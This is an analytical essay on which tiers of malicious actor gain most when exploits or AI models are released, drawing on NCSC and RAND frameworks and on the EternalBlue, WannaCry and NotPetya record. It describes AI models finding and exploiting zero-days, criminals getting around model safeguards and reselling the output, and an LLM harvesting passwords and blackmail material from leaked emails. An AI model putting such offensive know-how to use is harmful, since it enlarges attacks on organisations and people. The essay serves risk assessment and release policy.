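# Which Malicious Actors Gain Most When a Capability Is Released

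## What are the tiers of malicious actor, and what counts as a gain?

Methods of attack rarely stay with the people who develop them. Intelligence agencies lose hacking tools to leaks, spyware firms sell theirs, researchers publish working demonstrations of software flaws, and AI companies release models that can write code or explain laboratory work. Every such release gives a capability to people who lacked it, some of whom will use it to do harm. These malicious actors range from bored teenagers to intelligence services with billions to spend. Which of them gains most matters to anyone deciding whether to release a capability, to whom and in what form. A common answer is that states already have most harmful capabilities, so release mainly helps criminals with few resources. Judging that answer requires evidence, as well as clear definitions of an actor and a gain.

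Suppose someone posts a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to make a system do what its owner does not want) for a popular brand of office server. A novice runs it against random addresses and gets into a few small firms. A ransomware group, which locks companies' files and demands payment, adds the exploit to an operation that already has negotiators and money launderers, and breaks into more companies each month. An intelligence service may have known about the flaw for two years. If so, it learns nothing from the code and stands to lose its secret access once the manufacturer issues a fix.

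Something similar happened in 2025 with a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of the kit in narrowly targeted operations in February 2025. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group planted it on compromised Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were running it on many fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency from any iPhone user who visited. Google could not tell how the kit changed hands but suspects a second-hand market. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm iVerify knew of no earlier publicly known mass exploitation of iPhones. The last group to get the kit used it most widely, which is one of several senses in which a group could gain most.

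A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists yet. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* explains that once the maker issues a fix, the flaw counts as "known", and attackers have to look for systems that nobody has updated. There are many such systems. The Russia-linked group RomCom exploited a flaw in WinRAR, a file-compression program, before its maker fixed it on 30 July 2025. SecurityWeek's *APTs, Cybercriminals Widely Exploiting WinRAR Vulnerability* describes Russian and Chinese state-backed groups and ordinary criminals still exploiting the flaw months later.

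A commodity tool is one that an attacker can download, buy or rent without being able to build it. NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) contrasts these with bespoke tools, which take specialist knowledge to make. It notes that bespoke tools usually become commodities once someone discovers them in use, sometimes within days. Attackers of every skill level often try commodity tools first.

### The three tiers

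The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has a simple scheme for ranking attackers. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, an assessment from January 2024, divides them by skill and resources:

- The low tier consists of less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists, who hack for a political cause. They have novice skills and little money.
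- The middle tier consists of organised crime groups, companies that sell hacking tools to governments, and states that are capable without being among the best. They have real skill but work under some constraints.
- The top tier consists of the most capable states, with deep expertise and ample funds.

The NCSC designed this scheme to forecast how much AI would help each group over two years, and its ratings vary with the stage of the attack. Other schemes group attackers differently. CyBOK's *Adversarial Behaviours*, part of a reference work on cyber security, sorts them by motive. Skill and money are poor guides to what an attacker wants, and two groups in the same tier can do very different amounts of damage with the same tool.

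RAND, an American research organisation, has a finer scale with five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the scale to set out what it would take to stop increasingly capable thieves from copying an AI model's weights, the learned parameters that hold its abilities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels for the theft of research ideas.

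RAND grades each operation, so one actor can appear at several levels. An untargeted attack on the whole internet counts as OC1 even when experienced hackers launch it. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) adapted RAND's levels into five attacker tiers, AT1 to AT5, to estimate the harm that people with AI tools might do to outside victims. They warn against treating the two scales as equivalent, so the table matches them only as a rough guide.

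| Tier | RAND level | People, time and maximum budget for one operation | Anterola and colleagues | Typical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | AT1 | Phishing, off-the-shelf malware |
| Low | OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | AT2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms |
| Middle | OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million | AT3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies |
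| Top, and some of the middle | OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | AT4 | Zero-day attacks on well-defended organisations, attacks through suppliers |
| Top | OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | AT5 | Disruption of critical infrastructure, compromise on a national scale |

Some actors don't fit these tiers neatly. AT2 includes ransomware "affiliates", who may be unskilled but use tools from a middle-tier gang. OC3 includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have little money and no team but already have access. RAND grouped them with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. That grouping makes sense for planning security, but it is a poor guide to who benefits from a leak. RAND acknowledges that any single scale hides differences in funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure.

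States belong to both the middle and top tiers, so treating them as one group hides large differences in capability. RAND cites a US Department of Defense budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million, which may be a tenth to a fifth of its military budget. Even excluding training, the Pentagon's budget is roughly five to nine times larger. Many other governments buy their tools. IET, reporting on an NCSC study, says 80 countries bought intrusion software over ten years, some of it as effective as tools developed by states. A leaked American exploit would add nothing to the American arsenal, but it might add something to North Korea's and a good deal to that of a government that had been renting from a vendor.

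### Uplift, baseline and forms of release

Uplift is how much more an actor can do, or how much more harm it causes, with a released capability than without it. Most disagreements about uplift are about the baseline, which is what the actor could do, build, buy or steal without the release.

RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative cost for buying or developing an exploit for the Chrome browser. A small gang could never raise that much, so a free copy gives it an exploit it could not otherwise have had. A state agency that already has a stock of exploits and staff who produce more pays far less than the full price for each new attack, so a free copy saves it little.

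The baseline also needs a date. AI companies publish thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they promise extra safeguards, and Anterola and colleagues found that these use different baselines. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber attacks uses a world without generative AI. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses the tools of 2021, and its cyber thresholds have no stated baseline. A model released today could show large uplift over the tools of 2021 and almost none over a rival model that anyone could download last month. The second comparison gives the marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what is already available elsewhere. Marginal risk is usually more relevant to a single release decision, but each release also raises the baseline for the next one, and many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

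How much of a capability an attacker gets depends on the release condition, meaning how others can access it. The widest condition for AI models is open weights, which lets anyone download the model, run it privately, modify it and remove its safeguards. With a public service, anyone can send requests to the model, but it stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can filter requests and ban users. Some developers restrict a service to vetted users, which keeps out many attackers, but a determined one can still get in through a front company, a stolen account or an insider. The narrowest condition is internal use only, though employees can still misuse the model and outsiders can still steal it.

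Leaks and thefts override the developer's choice about how to release a model. A leak immediately and irreversibly turns a restricted model into an open-weight one. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. A theft gives the model only to the thief, at least at first. Stealing from a well-defended company takes skill, so theft probably favours the upper tiers, while a leaked model is available to everyone. Exploits and hacking tools spread in much the same ways, except that they are sold or rented rather than offered as a public service.

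### Four meanings of "gains most"

NCSC's own analysts ran into the ambiguity when they assessed the trade in commercial hacking tools. Should they look at who has a capability and what those people do with it, or at how accessible it is and so how widely people might use it? The NCSC team settled on "all of the above", which is reasonable for an assessment but does not name a winner. At least four things could be meant:

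- the largest relative improvement, compared with what the actor could do before
- the largest absolute improvement, in extra successful attacks per actor
- the most new attackers, people who would not have attacked at all without the release
- the most added harm, summed over everyone in the tier

Relative and absolute gains are easy to confuse. In its 2024 assessment, NCSC rates the low tier's gain in phishing and similar trickery as "significant", but adds "from low base". A large relative gain from a low base can still be small in absolute terms.

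Anterola and colleagues use a standard formula for added harm. Expected harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. Added harm is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. A release can therefore add harm by increasing the number of attempts, their chance of success, or the harm from each success.

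The example below uses the office-server exploit again, but assumes that the intelligence services did not already have it. The figures are invented, and the number of successful break-ins represents N × P.

| | Novices | Ransomware groups | Intelligence services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active attackers, before and after | 500 → 2,000 | 50 → 60 | 10 → 10 |
| Break-ins per attacker per year | 0.1 → 0.5 | 20 → 30 | 100 → 120 |
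| Relative improvement | 5 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Absolute improvement per attacker | 0.4 | 10 | 20 |
| New attackers | 1,500 | 10 | 0 |
| Harm per break-in | $5,000 | $1 million | $2 million |
| Added harm per year | $4.75 million | $800 million | $400 million |

Novices have the largest relative improvement and account for the most new attackers. Intelligence services have the largest absolute improvement, because they already have the staff and target lists to use an additional way of breaking in immediately. Ransomware groups add the most harm, because their break-ins rise from 1,000 to 1,800 a year and each causes $1 million in harm.

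The result in the last row is also the easiest to overturn. If a break-in by an intelligence service does $5 million of harm instead of $2 million, the services add $1 billion of harm and overtake the ransomware groups. Novices could also overtake the ransomware groups, but only if more than 320,000 were active after the release.

Harm per break-in is hard to estimate because it depends on what the intruder does next. *Multiple Threat Actors Race to Exploit React2Shell Across Espionage and Criminal Operations* (2025) describes the first week or so after attackers began exploiting one software flaw. Espionage groups linked to China installed custom backdoors, while criminals installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. The mining programs use some of the victim's computing power. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from the backdoors in dollars, and the cybercrime estimate that Anterola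 and colleagues base their model on leaves out stolen intellectual property. Dollar figures therefore probably understate the harm done by the top tier.

With these invented numbers, release mainly helps attackers with few resources if gain is measured by relative improvement or the number of new attackers, but not by absolute improvement or harm.

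## Why would a capability that states already have mainly help criminals?

The idea that release mainly helps criminals depends on five premises:

1. The most capable states already have the capability.
2. A release gives nothing to those who already have it.
3. Criminals do not have it.
4. Criminals can use it once they get it.
5. The harm they then add is large.

If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows. But "criminals" covers both the low and middle tiers, and a premise can be true of a ransomware gang but false of a novice. Much of the disagreement about who gains most comes from grouping the two together.

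### Who makes the argument

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) make almost exactly this argument in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, a study of how large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, could change the profits from cyber attacks. They leave states out because those attempting sophisticated attacks "already have all the resource they could need", so the models of the time probably would not help them much. The criminals in the paper are a capable group that already runs ransomware or large phishing campaigns, or develops its own zero-days, but is short of money and staff time.

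Their second reason is that models were still worse than expert humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. That reason is now much weaker. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Claude Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

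For biology, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, make a more careful version of the argument, which they limit to relative gains. They write that states and groups with similar resources "may receive less relative uplift because their baseline capabilities are already high", but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms to an actor with specialists, private data and automated laboratories.

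Anterola and colleagues assume this argument in their model of cyber harm. They do not assume that a model like Mythos materially helps state operations, because those need rare access to targets, long-term stealth and strategic intent. They acknowledge that the large share of harm from the lowest tiers in their results reflects a modelling choice, so the results are not independent evidence for the argument.

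*Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott 2024), an Atlantic Council report, provides the best support for the fifth premise. Hamin and Scott ask separately whether AI makes skilled attackers more capable and whether it lets new people become attackers. More capable experts are mainly a problem for national security, through espionage and conflict. New attackers would add to the number of attacks, and Hamin and Scott doubt that organisations would cope with a surge, even of unsophisticated ones. Many organisations already suffer breaches every year, and there is little evidence that attackers have run out of weaknesses to exploit.

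### Where the premises are weak

The first premise, that states already have the capability, is most likely to hold for a leaked exploit, but only for the state that wrote it. Several other states used EternalBlue, an American exploit that leaked in 2017. The premise is less certain for AI models, because companies build the most capable ones and a state does not automatically have an equivalent. The leading intelligence agencies can find zero-days, but CSIS reports that Mythos identified thousands of serious ones, and it seems doubtful that any agency could match that with human staff alone.

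An actor that already has a capability can still benefit from a second way of doing the same thing, which can save labour and hide who did it. The second premise leaves this out because it treats a capability as something an actor either has or lacks. CSIS points out that AI-written code and emails lack many of the habits and language errors that investigators use to identify an attacker. States have more reason than most to avoid being identified, since it can lead to sanctions and indictments.

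Whether criminals lack a capability depends on what else they can download. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, open-weight models are now close enough to the best models to be very useful for several kinds of offensive cyber task. It cites an independent safety evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, did about as well on structured cybersecurity tasks as the leading American models available at its release. The third premise therefore gets weaker with each open-weight release.

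The two kinds of criminal probably differ most on the fourth premise. CSIS notes that AI-generated attack code often contains significant errors and that less skilled operators frequently miss them. Hamin and Scott saw the same problem when they gave novices hacking exercises. In biology, Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain information and help with troubleshooting but still lack expertise and laboratory skills. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, which lets them act on the same information.

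### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much depends on absorption, the share of a released capability that an actor can use. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, with invented numbers, and does not come from the literature:

**gain per actor = max(0, absorption × released level − baseline)**

The released level and the baseline are scores out of 100. The formula uses "max" because an actor that can already do better than the released tool ignores it, so its gain is zero rather than negative. Suppose the released level is 80.

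| Actor | Baseline | Absorption | Level it can use | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top state | 90 | 1.0 | 80 | 0 |
| Middle-tier group | 50 | 0.9 | 72 | 22 |
| Novice, raw tool | 10 | 0.3 | 24 | 14 |
| Novice, packaged tool | 10 | 0.8 | 64 | 54 |

The middle-tier group gains most from the raw tool. The novice starts much further behind but cannot use most of what it gets. If someone packages the tool with a simple interface and instructions, the novice's absorption rises to 0.8 and its gain to 54. Much less packaging would also change the ranking, because the novice overtakes the middle-tier group once its absorption passes 0.4.

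The state gains nothing only because the released level is below 90. At a released level of 100, the state would gain 10, the middle-tier group 40, and the novice 20 with the raw tool or 70 with the packaged one. The lower tiers would still gain more per actor than the state.

The harm added by each type of actor is its gain multiplied by the number of actors and by the harm each does per point gained. If 60 middle-tier groups each add $500,000 of harm a year per point, they add $660 million a year in total. If 2,000 novices each add $1,000 a year per point, they add $28 million with the raw tool and $108 million with the packaged one. Even with the packaged tool, more than 12,000 novices would have to be active to add more harm than the middle tier. That could happen, because packaging also attracts people who would not otherwise have tried.

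The formula measures capability but not capacity, meaning how many operations an actor can run. A state with a baseline of 90 scores zero even if the released tool would let it run twice as many operations with the same staff. If capacity is what limits the top tier, that score is a poor guide to how much states would gain.

### Why the middle tier might gain most

Political scientist Michael Horowitz studied a similar question about weapons in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which explains why some military innovations spread widely and others do not. Under his "adoption-capacity theory", two things largely determine who adopts an innovation once actors know about it: how much it costs to buy or build (financial intensity), and how well the adopter can change the way it recruits, trains and operates (organisational capital). According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's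 summary of the book, an adopter needs both the money and the organisational capital.

Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* describes how the theory applies to several cases:

- Aircraft carriers are expensive and hard to organise a navy around. Most countries gave up on matching the American fleet and bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter it.
- Nuclear weapons are expensive but need less organisational change. They widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else, though falling costs later let in new adopters.
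- Suicide bombing costs little but demands a lot of an organisation. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while older and previously successful groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not.

A release removes much of the financial barrier, because someone else has already paid for development. The main remaining obstacle is organisation. This should favour middle-tier actors, which generally have skilled staff and working routines but could not have afforded to develop the capability themselves.

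This is an inference from Horowitz's theory, and some of his own cases fit it poorly. The older terrorist groups were experienced and well organised, which seems to have made it harder for them to change. Germany gained on Britain after the dreadnought battleship appeared partly because it had no large, outdated fleet to replace. The ability to change is what helps, and it does not necessarily rise with skill or money. It is also hard to measure. Horowitz uses a terrorist group's age as a proxy for its flexibility, while critics writing in H-Diplo | ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, argue that size would be better. Neither age nor size is a good guide to an attacker's tier, so the theory supports the emphasis on absorption better than it supports any particular ranking.

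The more direct evidence for the middle tier is a judgement by the security firm CrowdStrike, which CSIS quotes and endorses. CrowdStrike expects AI to benefit moderately resourced actors most, such as North Korea and Akira, a criminal group that has hit more than 250 organisations. CSIS argues that such actors know enough to check a model's output but previously lacked the resources to work at this speed and scale, and that states like Russia and China have only refined what they could already do. This is an expert assessment based on observed attacks, and CSIS does not measure how much each tier gained.

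### How cheap labour makes more victims profitable

Carlini and colleagues explain why a criminal group could gain a lot from AI that is no better than its own staff. They use a simple equation for the value of an attack to someone who only wants money:

**value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit**

Human labour is expensive, so attackers have had to choose between putting a lot of work into one valuable target, such as a bank, and running the same generic attack on millions of people. Ransomware is popular because it suits the second approach. Almost everyone wants their files back, so the attacker does not need to know anything about the victim.

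The same equation explains why attackers neglect software with few users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Suppose, with invented figures, that each victim is worth $1. An exploit that costs $1 million and reaches 10 million users makes $9 million. An exploit that costs $20,000 and reaches 10,000 users loses $10,000, so nobody builds it. If AI cuts that cost to $2,000, the attack makes $8,000, and a group that repeats it for a thousand small programs makes $8 million from exploits it already knew how to build.

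AI could also raise the profit from each victim. Carlini and colleagues tested this on a public collection of half a million emails sent and received by 150 Enron employees. A conventional search tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were correct. An LLM found more than 600, and over 95% were correct. Searching the whole collection cost $1.50 with the conventional tool and roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest LLM services. The researchers calculated that the extra cost is worthwhile if a stolen password is worth more than 40 cents, assuming that weeding out false hits costs nothing. Without human guidance, the LLM also found personal secrets that a criminal could use for blackmail.

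They concede that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but they expect falling prices to change that. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheap models they tested, was more precise than the original GPT-4 was at launch and cost a hundredth as much.

Errors matter less in this kind of attack than in most uses of AI. If 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a nonexistent flaw, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. This partly answers the objection that novices cannot spot a model's mistakes, because someone running thousands of cheap attempts does not need to. They still need a system that works most of the time, and building one takes skill.

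The new victims would be people and firms that attackers used to ignore. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses companies that spend little on security because they assume they are not worth attacking. As the cost of each additional attack falls, these companies become worth attacking, and they face more attackers more often. If this is right, middle-tier criminals could do a lot more harm without becoming much more skilled.

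### Why the top tier might gain most

Cheap labour is useful to states too, and they can afford more of it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a way to think about this by studying what happens as training an AI model gets cheaper. In 2017, training a system to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021, it cost $5.

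In their model, performance is p = f(i), where i is the money an actor spends on computing and f is the efficiency with which money turns into performance. Better chips and algorithms raise f(i) for every i. This has two effects:

- The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it.
- The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance, so every actor improves, including the leaders.

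They borrowed both effects from earlier work on data by Tucker and colleagues, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

Pilz and colleagues use the example of a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, and finally the individual. By the time the individual has X, the large investor has much more advanced capabilities. People who look only at the individual's dramatic gain can miss that the large investor has advanced too. In practice, leaders also tend to increase their budgets faster than others, which widens the gap.

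This model covers gradual improvement, but when a developer releases an AI model's weights, the individual gets X at once without paying to train anything. Pilz and colleagues describe this as a way around the investment barrier. The release also removes the leader's advantage in that model, at least until the leader builds a better one.

The leader still has more capacity, however. Pilz and colleagues point out that large investors can run more copies of a model, and run them faster, even when nobody has a better model. They are discussing defence, but the same applies to attack. A state with its own data centres could run a released model against thousands of targets at once, and it has the analysts to use the results. A gang has to pay for each run out of its profits. This would also explain how a small relative improvement for states could have the larger absolute effect that Chan and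 colleagues expect.

Which of these effects matters more probably depends on the task. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so further progress made little difference and others could catch up. Phishing may be similar, since an email only has to be convincing enough. Other tasks are contests, where success depends on being better than the opponent. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a tiny speed advantage can be worth a lot. Breaking into a well-defended network looks more like a contest, because the defenders improve too. That would favour the top tier, while tasks with a ceiling would favour everyone else.

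### What the NCSC forecast for each tier

The NCSC's forecasts roughly fit this pattern. Its January 2024 assessment rates five stages of an attack on a scale of minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

| Stage | Top tier | Middle tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (researching targets) | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other trickery and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
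| Tools (malware and exploits) | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement (spreading inside a network) | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Exfiltration (copying data out) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The low tier has the highest rating for finding targets and tricking people, and the lowest for moving around inside a network. All three tiers gain equally from help with stolen data. The middle tier never has the highest rating alone, which is hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's view that this tier benefits most.

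The ratings for tools are difficult to interpret. "Realistic possibility" describes how likely an uplift is, not how large, so it cannot be ranked against the other two. The NCSC also says in the accompanying text that any help with malware and exploits will be limited to attackers who are already capable, and will be small even for them, but its table gives novices a moderate uplift. Perhaps the NCSC was counting novices who could previously write no malware at all, but it does not explain. Hamin and Scott noted that the public version includes little of the reasoning behind its findings.

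The NCSC thought that advanced uses would require expertise, money and good training data, and that the most capable states were best placed to have all three. Some of these states might hold enough malware to train their own model. The NCSC also expected these requirements to matter less as better models spread, and was almost certain that capable criminal groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. In the worked example, these groups would be the middle tier, whose packaging raises the novice's absorption.

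The assessment of May 2025, which looks ahead to 2027, puts more emphasis on exploits. NCSC expected the most significant development to be AI that helps find software flaws and write code to exploit them. It made different predictions for different attackers:

- Only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term.
- Skilled attackers who could adapt a model or build their own would get better at finding and using zero-days.
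- Skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on available models and sell the results as a service.
- Novices would gain, again from a low base, in opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

The NCSC also judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027, and expected skilled people to remain involved.

Events in 2026 have so far been consistent with the forecast about automation, but attacks are getting closer to contradicting it. Defense One (2026) reported in July that attackers had used AI in some form at every stage of an attack. It quoted a report by the security firm Check Point on criminal groups that breached government agencies with AI as "the primary operator", though a company executive did not go as far as calling this fully autonomous hacking. According to The Record, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, has since warned that the most advanced AI already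 lets adversaries find and exploit flaws at scale. The expectation that only the most capable states would get the full benefit of AI now seems less likely to hold, because a company built Mythos and states have no monopoly on such models.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) found that AI did not consistently favour attackers of any one skill level. It modelled nine kinds of attack, rating the attackers on RAND's operational capacity scale, from OC1 (lowest) to OC5 (highest). For each kind, it estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine. Phishing by OC1 attackers had the largest proportional increase, but otherwise there was no clear relationship between an attacker's skill and the increase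 in harm. Expected harm fell for OC5 espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies.

Those falls deserve little weight. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used LLMs to simulate experts, and one human expert checked for implausible values. The LLMs generated the explanation that current AI tools would get in the way of elite attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than those in the baseline estimates, which may have produced part of the drop. Where humans and LLMs assessed the same scenario, the humans expected much larger increases in harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

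The estimates for OC4 attacks on large infrastructure are more informative because they depend on an identifiable capability. The LLMs estimated that the AI of late 2025 would help little with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to complete every task in the two benchmarks used would help much more. Mythos, announced about six months later, could write working exploits for major browsers and operating systems, so the low estimate is probably out of date.

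## Who used state-built exploits once they leaked?

The best-documented test of the argument is EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) built and then lost control of. It uses a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network. Because it works without the victim clicking on anything, it is suitable for a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next.

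### EternalBlue after the leak

The NSA kept the flaw that EternalBlue exploits to itself for more than five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools and tried to auction the rest, but found no buyer. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft that thieves might have EternalBlue, and Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published the exploit along with DoublePulsar, a backdoor that gives an attacker continuing access to a machine, and FuzzBunch, a program for managing such tools. Microsoft's fix was already available, so EternalBlue worked only on computers whose owners had not updated them.

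Within two weeks of the leak, the tools had infected more than 200,000 systems, and nobody knows who caused most of the infections. Some of the first users were ordinary criminals. The security firm Proofpoint found that by 2 May at the latest, a gang was using EternalBlue and DoublePulsar to install Adylkuzz, a cryptocurrency-mining program. Adylkuzz then closed the security hole to keep rivals out, which may have protected some of its victims from the next attack.

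That attack was WannaCry, a ransomware worm that appeared on 12 May. It infected between 200,000 and 300,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals, before a researcher found a way to switch it off. Damage estimates range from about $4 billion to more than $8 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread through company networks using EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit, along with Mimikatz, a public tool that extracts passwords from a computer's memory. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. There is no good count of infected machines. Microsoft saw NotPetya on more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine on the first day, and the shipping company Maersk said it had to reinstall 45,000 PCs.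 A White House assessment put the damage at $10 billion, and several governments blamed the Russian military.

Criminals went on using EternalBlue for years. A gang that steals online banking details was using it by September 2017. Proofpoint counted 526,000 infected machines in Smominru, a cryptocurrency-mining network that had earned its operators up to $3.6 million by January 2018. Millions of machines were still vulnerable in late 2018. People also wrongly blamed EternalBlue for some attacks. The *New York Times* linked it to a 2019 ransomware attack on Baltimore, but one of the reporters later accepted that the exploit was not involved.

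| User | Tier | Start | Machines infected | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly unidentified users of the leaked tools | Unknown | April 2017 | More than 200,000 in two weeks | No estimate |
| North Korea (WannaCry) | Middle | May 2017 | 200,000 to 300,000 | $4 billion to more than $8 billion |
| Criminal miners (Smominru) | Low or middle | May 2017 | 526,000 | No estimate; income up to $3.6 million |
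| Russia (NotPetya) | Top | June 2017 | No reliable total | $10 billion |

### What North Korea and Russia gained

Two states caused nearly all the damage that anyone has estimated, which suggests that release did not mainly help criminals with few resources. These estimates leave out years of smaller criminal attacks, because nobody has added up the losses. But it would take 140,000 break-ins costing $100,000 each to match the lower estimates for WannaCry and NotPetya, which total $14 billion.

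North Korea's gain is unusually easy to see because there was an earlier version of WannaCry. Symantec, a security firm, reported in May 2017 that attackers had used almost identical ransomware in February, March and April. That version spread with stolen passwords and reached only a small number of organisations. The main change in May was the addition of EternalBlue, which makes this closer to a controlled comparison than most real cases. North Korea already had people who could write ransomware, but they had no way to spread it automatically to strangers' computers until the leak supplied one.

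The leaked exploit made WannaCry far more harmful, but victims paid North Korea only about $140,000 in ransom, a tiny fraction of the damage. If uplift were measured by attackers' earnings, WannaCry would rank below Smominru.

Russia's gain is harder to judge. Russian military hackers had already cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, before the leak. For NotPetya, they got into thousands of companies through a compromised software supplier, and Mimikatz helped them reach machines that had Microsoft's fix. NotPetya would probably have done serious damage without the NSA's exploits, though it would have spread less, so it seems wrong to attribute the full $10 billion in damage to the leak.

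Russia may also have had the tools before the public did. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, suspected Russian involvement in the Shadow Brokers' leak, but nobody has proved it. If he was right, Russia gained deniability from publication rather than new exploits, because using an exploit that anyone can download doesn't identify the attacker.

North Korea can fairly be described as acting as a criminal in WannaCry, since it was demanding ransoms. But if "criminals" includes a government with a cyber budget of hundreds of millions of dollars, then saying that release mainly helps criminals no longer means that it mainly helps people with few resources.

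### Did other states already have the NSA's tools?

At least one other state probably had some of these exploits before they leaked. In 2019 Symantec's *Buckeye* described an espionage group, also called Buckeye, that was using a version of DoublePulsar by 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published theirs. Symantec does not name countries, but researchers have linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*.

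Buckeye delivered the backdoor with its own exploit tool, which combined two Windows flaws. Two of the NSA exploits that later leaked also used one of these flaws. The other was a zero-day that Microsoft did not fix until March 2019. Symantec could not establish how Buckeye got the NSA's code. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the group captured network traffic from an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from it. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, which suggests that it had only part of the collection.

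This only partly supports the premise that capable states already have such tools, because Symantec did not find Buckeye using EternalBlue itself. The case also suggests that a secret tool can spread without a leak, since every use gives the victim a chance to copy it. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) similarly argues that one country's reuse of a tool opens the way for other attackers to do the same.

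Buckeye's attacks also differed greatly from those after the leak. Symantec found them in Hong Kong, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam, and thinks they were probably meant to steal information. Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News he was surprised that the group had used the tools for two years without anyone noticing. After the leak, closely related tools disrupted hospitals and ports around the world. A state that already has a capability may be using it sparingly, so knowing that one state has it is little help in predicting the harm that other states will do with it.

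Independent discovery of the same flaw also seems fairly rare. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), examined more than 200 zero-day exploits. The exploits and their underlying flaws survived for an average of 6.9 years before public disclosure, and in a typical year outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile. That figure excludes discoveries that other governments kept secret, so the true overlap between states is probably higher. Still, a state with many exploits may not have the one that leaks.

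### Hacking Team

Even an attacker with its own zero-days may want a leaked one. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of files from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. The files included a working exploit for Flash, then a very common browser add-on, and no fix existed.

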